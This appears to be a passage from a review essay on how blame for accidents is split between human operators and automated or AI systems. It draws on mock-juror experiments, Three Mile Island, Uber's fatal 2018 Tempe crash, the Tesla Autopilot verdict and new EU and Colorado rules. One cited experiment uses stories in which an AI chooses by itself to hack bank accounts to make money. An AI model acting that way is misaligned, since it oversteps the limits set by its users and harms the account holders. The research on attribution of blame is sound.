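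Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested the model on 199 US adults acting as mock jurors in cases where a generative AI system was involved in harm. The jurors answered yes-or-no questions about each party's causal role, duty and capacity, then divided the fault in percentages. The model predicted well which party would get more fault, but not how much more. Where two parties had caused the harm unintentionally, the one with more duty and capacity got at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, against 58% when the researchers shuffled the percentages at random. But parties with identical answers got shares within ten points of each other only 37% of the time, against 27% by chance.

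People may not work through the questions in order, either. Spellman argues in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals* that judgements of blame and cause may influence each other as people imagine how events could have gone differently. Someone already angry with the inspector may find it easier to believe he could have seen the crack.

### Three Mile Island

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest operator can be blamed despite having had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's metaphor, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

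One of her main cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the plant's water supply. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure but stuck open. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reported that a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators believed it had closed, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators feared the system was overfilling and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. If they had left the pumps alone, the reactor core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open.

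The operators had therefore made the accident much worse. Preventing it was their job, but they had little capacity to do so. More than 100 alarms went off, with no way to pick out the important ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that recorded alarms fell more than an hour behind. In 1977, a similar valve had stuck open at another plant, where operators had also wrongly interfered with the pumps. The reactor's manufacturer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) both investigated, but neither told other plants what operators should do.

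Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980), in *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*, examined the control room for the NRC. They found that a short operator standing at the front panels could not see 26% of the displays on the vertical panels. Training met the government's standards, but only 5% of it took place on a simulator. They concluded that the errors came from poor equipment design, information, procedures and training, not from deficiencies in the operators. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, similarly say of industrial disasters in general that organisations often know about the hazards beforehand but don't act on them.

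The first news reports gave a simpler account. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story led with the operators' mistakes and mentioned the plant's design only at the end. Elish reports that this coverage drew on press releases from the plant's management, the state governor's office and the NRC. Two of these three sources had reasons to prefer human error as the explanation.

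Elish's historical method can establish that this happened and how, but not how often, because she chose accidents that illustrate the idea, including the crash of Air France flight 447. It also can't show that the public would have blamed the operators less if they had run the plant by hand, or that newspaper readers believed the headlines. Elish calls the concept a "provocation" and gives a counterexample. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the New York Times blamed a computer mistake in its headline. The press reported those accidents only after months of investigation, and the technicians' only sign of the fault had been patients' complaints of pain.

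Her claim that people misattribute responsibility also depends on how much blame the operators deserved. The President's Commission called inappropriate operator action the major factor that turned the incident into a serious accident. It also concluded that such an accident was "eventually inevitable", given the deficiencies in training, procedures and design. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the Commission attributed those deficiencies to the plant's owner, its suppliers and the NRC. The operators therefore deserved some of the blame that the headlines gave them, but not all of it.

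### Two drivers in one car

Experiments can change whether the operator's partner is a machine while keeping everything else the same, a comparison that history rarely allows. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) had 786 people read about a car with a main driver and a standby driver. In one story, the main driver heads towards a pedestrian and the standby driver fails to swerve, so both make a mistake. In the other, the main driver is on a safe course but the standby driver swerves into a pedestrian. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100. The table shows the two ratings combined.

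| Main driver | Standby driver | Both err: main driver | Both err: standby driver | Only the standby driver errs: standby driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 | 84 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 | 84 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 | 87 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 | 81 |

When only the standby driver made a mistake, people blamed a machine about as much as a human. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, people blamed the human more, whichever of the two was the main driver. They blamed the human about as much as when both drivers were human, but they rated the machine's blame 10 to 15 points lower than when both drivers were machines. The human therefore did not take over the machine's blame, contrary to what the crumple-zone metaphor suggests.

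A second experiment with 779 people gave similar results. A fully automated car that failed to swerve scored 76, compared with 49 or 60 when it shared control with a person. People thought the human and machine drivers were equally competent, so a low opinion of the machine's ability does not explain the difference. In a third experiment, with 973 people, the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, and participants blamed humans and machines about equally. The leniency towards machines may therefore apply only to clear mistakes.

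The human driver in these stories could have swerved, so the stories do not test whether people blame someone who had little control. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* tests this more directly and finds that people do blame these drivers for crashes they could not reasonably avoid. It notes that the drivers may be out of the loop when the automation suddenly fails.

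Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found in two studies that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, however difficult the situation was. This seems to contradict the first set of results, but these studies compared an automated vehicle with a human driving a car, whereas people in the shared-car experiments judged two drivers of the same car. A machine can get more blame than a human in the first comparison and less in the second.

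That explains only part of the disagreement. Awad and colleagues also included drivers with no partner, and a fully automated car that failed to swerve got the same rating, 76, as a human who failed to swerve. The rest of the disagreement may come from the driving situations used, or from a change in people's views of automated cars between the studies.

### A worker paired with an AI

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on office work, with 1,801 people in total. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either a colleague or an AI system. Auditors then found the pair responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but did not say which of them had caused it. Participants used a slider to divide the responsibility between the two.

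Participants gave the employee 7 to 14 more points out of 100 when the partner was an AI than when it was a human colleague. The gap was similar for a filing error and for falsified financial information. It also appeared when participants imagined that they were the employee. In the fourth experiment, they gave themselves 56 points with an AI partner and 45 with a colleague. When the employee was someone called Jo, the scores were 64 with an AI and 55 with a colleague. Participants blamed themselves less than they blamed Jo, but they did not use the AI to excuse themselves.

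A slider can't show whether people blamed the employee more or the AI less, because any point taken from one goes to the other. The car experiments suggest that people may have blamed the AI less. When a human main driver and a machine standby driver both made mistakes, the human's blame rating was 78 and the machine's was 53. The human's share of the total was 78/(78 + 53), or about 60%, compared with 50% when both drivers were human. A slider would show this as a ten-point increase for the human, although the human's own rating rose by only four points.

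Nyilasy and colleagues think people hold the AI less responsible because they see it as less free to choose its actions. Participants rated the employee as more autonomous when the partner was an AI, and this statistically accounts for 5.3 points of the 12.2-point gap in the second experiment. But they gave these ratings after dividing the responsibility, so some may have been justifying their earlier answer. The researchers also did not publish their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance (preregistration), which leaves more room to choose favourable analyses. The evidence in the first experiment was fairly weak (p = 0.036), but all four experiments found a similar result, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

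The researchers also argue that blame should have been split evenly, since nothing in the stories suggested that either partner was more at fault. This is debatable, because an employee may have a duty to check what the AI recommends, while an AI can't have a duty to anyone. The extra blame would be unfair if the employee had no real chance to catch the mistake, but the stories leave this open.

A small survey suggests that people may also accept responsibility for a machine they would work with. In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) asked 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, about a future ambulance whose crew would not have to touch the steering wheel or pedals. For a crash during ordinary driving, 21 said the crew on board would be most responsible, eight named the driving system or its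 manufacturer, and five named the fire department. For emergency driving, the numbers were 19, nine and six. The 18 people who named the crew both times assigned the crew about 85% of the responsibility on average.

A crew treating a patient could do little to prevent a crash, so these answers seem to reflect the crew's duty more than its control. But the survey did not specify whether the crew could stop the vehicle, and some respondents may have assumed that it could. The question was also about operational responsibility, not blame. One respondent was unwilling to use automated driving if drivers might have to answer for crashes that happened while the system was in control.

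### Who chose the harmful method

People sometimes blame an AI more than its user, especially when the AI chose how to do the job. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), about 160 people each read one of three stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts, and rated the user and the AI separately on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What happens in the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
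|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 87 | 47 |
| User tells the AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

The AI did the hacking in all three stories, but people blamed it most when it had chosen to hack. By the same logic, a programmer who tells an agent to delete a particular database would get more blame than one who asks it to free up some storage. The comparison is imperfect because a programmer at work may have a duty to supervise the agent, whereas the user in the stories had no such duty.

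Control explains only part of how people assign blame. They also hold a human more responsible than a machine for the same act. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking, people judged the human to be the greater cause whether or not the human had chosen the method. Carro and Lagnado also cite studies in which people blamed a robot less than a human for the same decision in agriculture, but judged the two about equally in health care.

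When the story included the AI's developer, people considered the developer a major cause and held the user, but not the AI, less responsible. An operator may therefore get less blame if people know who built the machine.

### When jurors can't blame the AI

An AI system can't be a defendant or pay compensation, so a jury that blames one has to assign its fault to someone else. Nguyen and colleagues tested how mock jurors would reassign that fault. Each juror judged two of four cases, and first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the AI's user and the AI itself. Of the 190 people who passed the researchers' checks on both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. They did so most often in the cases where the company had contributed to the harm, which involved a leaked manuscript and lost business data.

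The researchers then told the jurors that an AI can't bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again without it. In the manuscript case, three jurors who had first divided the fault the same way reassigned the AI's 15% differently.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three jurors | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
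| Juror B's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share to the company. Juror B increased everyone else's share in proportion. Juror C moved fault from both the AI and the company to the victim and the user.

In 73% of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user ended up with part of the AI's share. That figure includes Juror B and assumes that the company should take on all of the AI's fault, which some lawyers would argue but other people may dispute. If everyone's share should instead grow in proportion, as in Juror B's judgement, the victim or the user still got more than expected in 27% of judgements. Even some of that 27% may be ordinary inconsistency, because no group of jurors answered a second time with the AI still on the list.

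This shift of fault to users resembles what Elish describes, but she focuses on operators, and in this experiment some of the fault went to victims. Ten of the 26 judgements behind the lower figure shifted fault to the victim alone, which could reduce the victim's compensation.

### Radiologists who disagree with an AI

People can also blame an operator more when an AI caught something the operator missed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. Jurors were more likely to hold the radiologist culpable if an AI system had detected the abnormality. AZmed, a company that develops AI for radiology, reports in its blog post *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces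 lawsuits* that 72.9% found against the radiologist in that situation. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that jurors were more lenient when the AI had also missed the abnormality.

The AI made no error in this case, so the jurors had no machine error to blame. In the path model's terms, the AI's warning was evidence of the radiologist's capacity, because people may think that if a machine could find the bleed, the radiologist could have found it too. But jurors see only the warning that turned out to be correct. If most of the AI's warnings are false, as the sepsis model's were, a radiologist has good reason to doubt any one of them.

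According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, jurors seem to judge a radiologist less severely when they are told the AI's error rates. A hospital that uses such a system therefore has a reason to record how often the AI raises false alarms. That record would also help radiologists decide when to overrule the AI.

The radiologist's workflow also affected blame. In a follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged another hypothetical case, in which a radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion after reviewing a scan either once or twice. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after one review, compared with 53% after two. A second review is evidence of care, but it takes time. If jurors punish doctors mainly for disagreeing with an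 AI that turns out to be right, doctors have a reason to follow its advice even when they think it is wrong.

### What short stories leave out

Most of these experiments use vignettes, short invented stories that tell participants exactly what each party did. After a real accident, the facts come out slowly and some early reports are false. Awad and colleagues give the example of the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in May 2016. A rumour soon spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but nobody found evidence for it. Such reports can lead people to blame the operator, even if they would judge fairly with all the facts.

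A vignette also makes it easy to overestimate what the operator could have done. Participants can read that a driver failed to intervene without experiencing hours of watching a car that drives well. They also don't see a control room with 100 alarms sounding, or read the warnings that a manufacturer failed to pass on. Many vignettes leave out the employer. The slider for the bank employee ran only from the employee to the partner, so participants could not blame a manager who had set impossible targets.

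The participants also had nothing at stake. Someone who takes 56 of 100 points of responsibility for an imaginary loan error might accept less if they could lose their job or be sued. The mock jurors answered online surveys alone, whereas real jurors hear lawyers argue both sides and have to discuss the verdict with one another, which could correct or reinforce a hasty judgement about an operator.

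Researchers could test Elish's account more directly by showing one group the first headlines about an accident and another group the later findings about the control room. Both groups would then divide the blame among the operators, the managers, the manufacturer and the regulator. The first group could read the findings afterwards and answer again, which would show whether the early coverage had a lasting effect.

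## How investigators, courts and employers divide responsibility

Unlike newspaper readers, safety investigators, courts and employers have to act on their judgements about who or what was responsible for an accident. Investigators look for changes that would prevent another one. Courts decide who breached a legal duty and what the penalty or compensation should be. Employers decide whether to dismiss, retrain or keep the people involved. All three dealt with the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and they treated the operator and her employer very differently.

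| Institution | What it decides | Result for the operator | Result for Uber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety board | What would prevent another crash | Named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause | Named its poor safety management as a contributing factor |
| Prosecutors and criminal court | Whether anyone committed a crime | Guilty plea and probation | No charge |
| Employer | What to do about staff and procedures | Suspension, then redundancy | New safety department, crews and software |

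### The safety board's findings

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to monitor the road and the software, and to take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or another object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber also had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

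With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to delay hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm. After that second, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash, not to soften the impact. Uber relied on the operator to act instead.

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards where investigators say she had put it. She looked up about one second before the crash and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. Investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

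Uber had also removed other safeguards, including the Volvo's own emergency braking. This switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its braking system switched on. The car missed her in 17 and slowed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but a British research organisation's test with a moving dummy also found that the car would stop in time or slow considerably.

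About five months before the crash, Uber had replaced its two-person crews with single operators. It filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

Investigators can list all of these failures without deciding who deserves punishment. The NTSB says it does not assign fault or blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Its six recommendations, none of which concerned what should happen to Vasquez, went to the federal road safety regulator, the state of Arizona, an association of state vehicle administrators and Uber.

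However, the board has to name a probable cause, and it named the operator's failure to monitor the road. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. That order is debatable, because the board itself called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which Uber should have anticipated. But someone who reads only the first sentence of the probable cause statement will conclude that the operator caused the crash.

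Specialists in systems safety would resist ranking the causes. Kroll and colleagues explain that this approach treats accidents as the product of many interacting factors, and generally assumes that the people involved acted in good faith on the information they had. It explains well why Uber's safeguards failed together. It is less convincing about an operator who had a show playing on her phone, although it helps explain why nobody had noticed or stopped her.

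### One guilty plea

The prosecutor in Maricopa County, where Tempe lies, had worked with Uber before and passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. Yavapai's county attorney, Polk (2019), wrote in March that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Her letter gives no reasons. She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen" that night.

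Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation.

According to Newsday (2023), the prosecutor said at the hearing that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the vehicle without a second employee. Both points can be true, because she had a clear duty and could have looked up, but Uber had made it more likely that an operator would stop watching the road and that nobody would correct her.

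The lawyers also disputed what she had been looking at. They said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she read a work messaging program on a company phone. She had earlier told investigators that she was using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction at that time. She would not have been watching the road in either case, but if she was reading work messages, Uber's demands on her could have been more relevant to her guilt. Because of the plea, no jury had to decide between these accounts.

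It may have been easier to build a criminal case against Vasquez than against Uber. A video showed her looking away, while Uber contributed to the crash through many decisions about software, staffing and supervision. But Polk did not explain her decision in her letter, so this may not have been the reason.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family, as Fortune (2019) reports, so no civil jury divided the fault between the company, the operator and the victim.

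### What Uber did as an employer

Uber suspended Vasquez after the crash and laid her off when it closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. Its rules classed using a phone while driving as a "critical" infraction, for which the penalty was dismissal. But of the 18 operators it caught breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, it dismissed nine and gave the other nine more training.

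Those 18 cases don't show how common phone use was, because managers usually checked a recording only after someone had reported a possible violation. Nobody had reported Vasquez, who looked like a good operator in the company's records. She had driven the same route 73 times in autonomous mode without a reprimand, and received a reward for her performance in late 2017.

Uber then changed both the car and its operators' working conditions. If it had only dismissed the operator, the next one would have sat alone in the same car. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each vehicle, a limit of four hours per shift in the driver's seat, and a camera that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. The Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on. Uber's own simulation suggested that its revised software would have started braking more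 than four seconds before the original impact.

### How civil courts divide a loss

A civil court decides who must compensate the victim. In a US negligence case, the victim generally has to show that the defendant had a duty to take care and breached it, that the breach in fact caused the harm and was closely enough connected to it to count legally, and that the victim suffered real damage. The usual test of factual cause is whether the harm would have happened but for the breach. More than one person's breach can meet this test. Herzberg might have lived if Vasquez had been watching, if the Volvo's brakes had been active or if a second operator had been in the car.

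Under vicarious liability, an employer is usually liable for its employees' negligence at work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. The employer can also be negligent in its own right, for example by giving an operator too much to watch. Vicarious liability usually does not cover the negligence of independent contractors, so an operator's employment status can matter as much as what the operator did.

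Under product liability law, manufacturers can be liable for products that are defective or carry inadequate warnings. A manual that leaves out something the operator needs to know, as Boeing's did with the 737 MAX, could support a claim of inadequate warning. In Florida, a product can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if it is not reasonably safe because the manufacturer didn't use a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

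When several parties are at fault, a jury can give each a percentage. Suppose an automated forklift injures a delivery driver, whose losses come to $100,000. The jury finds the driver 10% at fault for leaving the marked path, the operator 20% for looking away, the warehouse company 30% for giving one person six machines to watch, and the manufacturer 40% for a defective sensor. Several legal rules could then apply. The table shows who would pay under the main ones, which Nguyen and colleagues set out.

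| Rule and circumstances | Visitor receives | Operator pays | Company pays | Manufacturer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays its own share; operator is an employee | $90,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| Each pays its own share; operator is a contractor | $90,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Joint and several liability; operator is an employee; manufacturer has no money | $90,000 | $0 | $90,000 | $0 |
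| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The first three rows apply comparative negligence, which reduces the visitor's compensation only by the 10% that was his own fault. Under the older rule of contributory negligence, he gets nothing because he was partly to blame. Joint and several liability lets him collect the full $90,000 from any defendant who can pay. Without it, he would get $40,000 less if the manufacturer had no money.

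The employee pays nothing in these examples because the company covers his share. He is still legally at fault, and the visitor could normally sue him personally, but it makes more sense to sue a company with money or insurance. He may still lose his job over his 20% share of the fault.

### The verdict against Tesla

In August 2025, a Florida jury divided responsibility for a crash that had happened in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S using its Autopilot driver-assistance system when he dropped his phone and began looking for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

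The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains. McGee had already settled a separate case with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. Jurors put the total compensation at $129 million, according to Stocktwits' *From $60M To $243M Penalty*, so Tesla's share was

0.33 × $129 million = $42.6 million

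The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, not to compensate. Tesla therefore owes about $243 million, even though the jury assigned the driver twice as much blame.

The plaintiffs argued that the car should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on that road, monitored the driver with a camera, and braked automatically for hazards outside its lane. Business groups supporting Tesla's appeal reply in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that no car in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They say that McGee was pressing the accelerator and overriding the car's safety features, that the technologies the plaintiffs wanted were not standard, and that more automatic braking could cause other crashes by reacting to hazards that aren't there.

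These groups have an interest in limiting manufacturers' liability, but Florida law does judge a design by the knowledge available when the product was made. Their argument is weakest on driver monitoring, because the technology already existed. By December 2018, Uber's test cars had cameras that detected inattention, although their use in a small professional fleet is weak evidence of what ordinary car buyers expected.

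A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026), and Tesla appealed. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). That limit would cut Tesla's bill to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the case as pending in August.

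McGee was a private driver in his own car, so the 67% is a poor guide to how a jury would treat someone at work. No employer had trained him, set his hours or told him to watch the machine. If he had been an employee driving for work, his employer might have had to cover his share, about $86 million. Jurors might also have found the employer negligent and given McGee a smaller percentage.

### New rules in Europe and Colorado

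Recent laws focus more on the companies that make and use AI than on the people who work with it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

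These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how overseers should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they can still do the work when an automated component is unavailable. It has no requirement like the minimum number of shifts for US reactor operators. The two articles also do not set a minimum time for each decision or settle whether a worker who misses an error is personally at fault. An overseer with training and authority but only two seconds per case would still have a strong excuse, but would have to base it on other law.

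The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects without proof of negligence. A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a third party also contributed. In the forklift example, if the court deducted 10% for the visitor's own fault, he could claim the whole remaining $90,000 from the manufacturer, and the operator's inattention would not reduce that amount.

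This makes blaming the operator less useful to a manufacturer when the victim claims compensation, but the manufacturer may still blame the operator afterwards. Under the directive, national law determines whether the manufacturer can recover part of the money from others at fault. An employee's protection against such a claim depends on national employment and liability rules.

In 2026, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a law that covers claims under the state's anti-discrimination law over important decisions that automated technology materially influenced. Nguyen and colleagues report that it divides responsibility between developers and deployers in proportion to their fault. A recruiter who forwards an AI system's discriminatory choices without reading them is not the developer or, if she is an employee, the deployer. Her carelessness would presumably count towards her employer's share,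 but that division alone doesn't determine what the employer may do to her.

Nguyen and colleagues propose a different rule for generative AI, partly because their mock jurors often shifted fault from the AI to victims. Anyone who deployed or used the AI without reasonable care would be jointly and severally liable. This would help victims collect compensation, but "used" could include an individual worker. Unless the employer has to pay on the worker's behalf, a worker with a small part of the fault could have to pay all the damages.

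### Whether a required overseer adds safety

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that legal requirements for human oversight often give people a job they are unable to do. The requirements can then make a flawed system seem acceptable and shift accountability from the agencies and vendors that chose it to the staff who work with it.

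Arizona's rules for testing self-driving cars treated human operators as a safeguard without requiring evidence that they could act as one. An order issued 17 days before Herzberg's death required companies testing cars with nobody inside to state in writing that the cars could reach a reasonably safe condition if the system failed. Companies that kept a person in the car were exempt, so Uber submitted no statement. A statement might not have helped much, since the state had no process for checking it.

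One reply is that employers can design oversight around what people can do, and then test it. Two to four seconds might have been enough for an attentive operator in Tempe, but it was hard to stay attentive through trip after trip that seldom required the operator to act. A second person and a camera that detects when the operator looks away address that difficulty directly, which an instruction to pay attention does not.

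The NTSB said only that these changes "begin" to address the lack of oversight, and it gave no figures on whether operators caught more errors afterwards. An employer could find out by staging faults on a closed course after a long uneventful drive, and comparing how many faults one operator and two operators catch, with and without the camera. If operators missed too many faults even under the best arrangement, the employer would have to improve the automation or stop testing on public roads.

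Green's own remedy is close to this reply. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and let the public review both. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what should happen without such evidence. Green would not let the system run, whereas someone who thinks an untested overseer is better than none would. The Tempe crash supports his position, because Uber left out other protections partly on the grounds that an operator was present.

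### Just culture

Investigators and employers need operators to report mistakes, including harmless ones. Operators have little reason to do so if they are usually fired for it. A "just culture" policy tries to solve this by basing the response on the kind of conduct instead of the damage it caused.

A common version has three categories. An honest error, such as misreading a display, leads to support and a search for causes in the equipment or procedures. Risky behaviour that the person did not recognise as dangerous, or thought was justified, leads to coaching. Recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, can lead to punishment. Managers may also ask whether a similarly trained colleague would have done the same in that situation. If so, replacing the person is unlikely to solve the problem.

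Suppose two operators look away from the road, one to enter a required note on the car's tablet and the other to watch a show. The first has made an error at most, and the employer should ask why the job required looking down. The second looks reckless, even if nothing happens on that trip. Under a policy based on damage, the employer would punish whichever operator happened to hit someone.

The boundary is harder to draw when a whole workforce has drifted into a bad habit. If many of Uber's operators used their phones and supervisors rarely checked, a new employee might have concluded that the ban was not meant seriously. That would make the behaviour more understandable and put more of the responsibility on managers, but watching a show would still be unsafe. Uber dismissed half of those it caught and retrained the rest, which could reflect careful distinctions of this kind or simply inconsistency.

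Experience in aviation supports the claim that people report more mistakes when they are protected. After Denmark changed its law in 2001 to let aviation staff report mistakes confidentially and without punishment, reports from air traffic control rose sharply. Controllers were probably reporting mistakes they had previously kept quiet, since they are unlikely to have suddenly made so many more. The increase does not show that flying became safer, because that depends on what managers do with the reports. A fairer test would be to introduce the policy at some sites before others and compare serious incidents as well as the number of reports.

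After the crash, Uber let any employee report a safety concern and request that testing stop. It also told investigators that it used its new attention camera as a coaching tool. These steps fit a just culture if staff trust them. But the company could also use the camera to gather evidence for dismissals, and operators might then learn to look attentive while thinking about something else.

Even if an employer promises not to discipline honest mistakes, a prosecutor may disagree about which mistakes were honest. An operator who reports looking away may be providing evidence for a criminal case unless the law protects the report.
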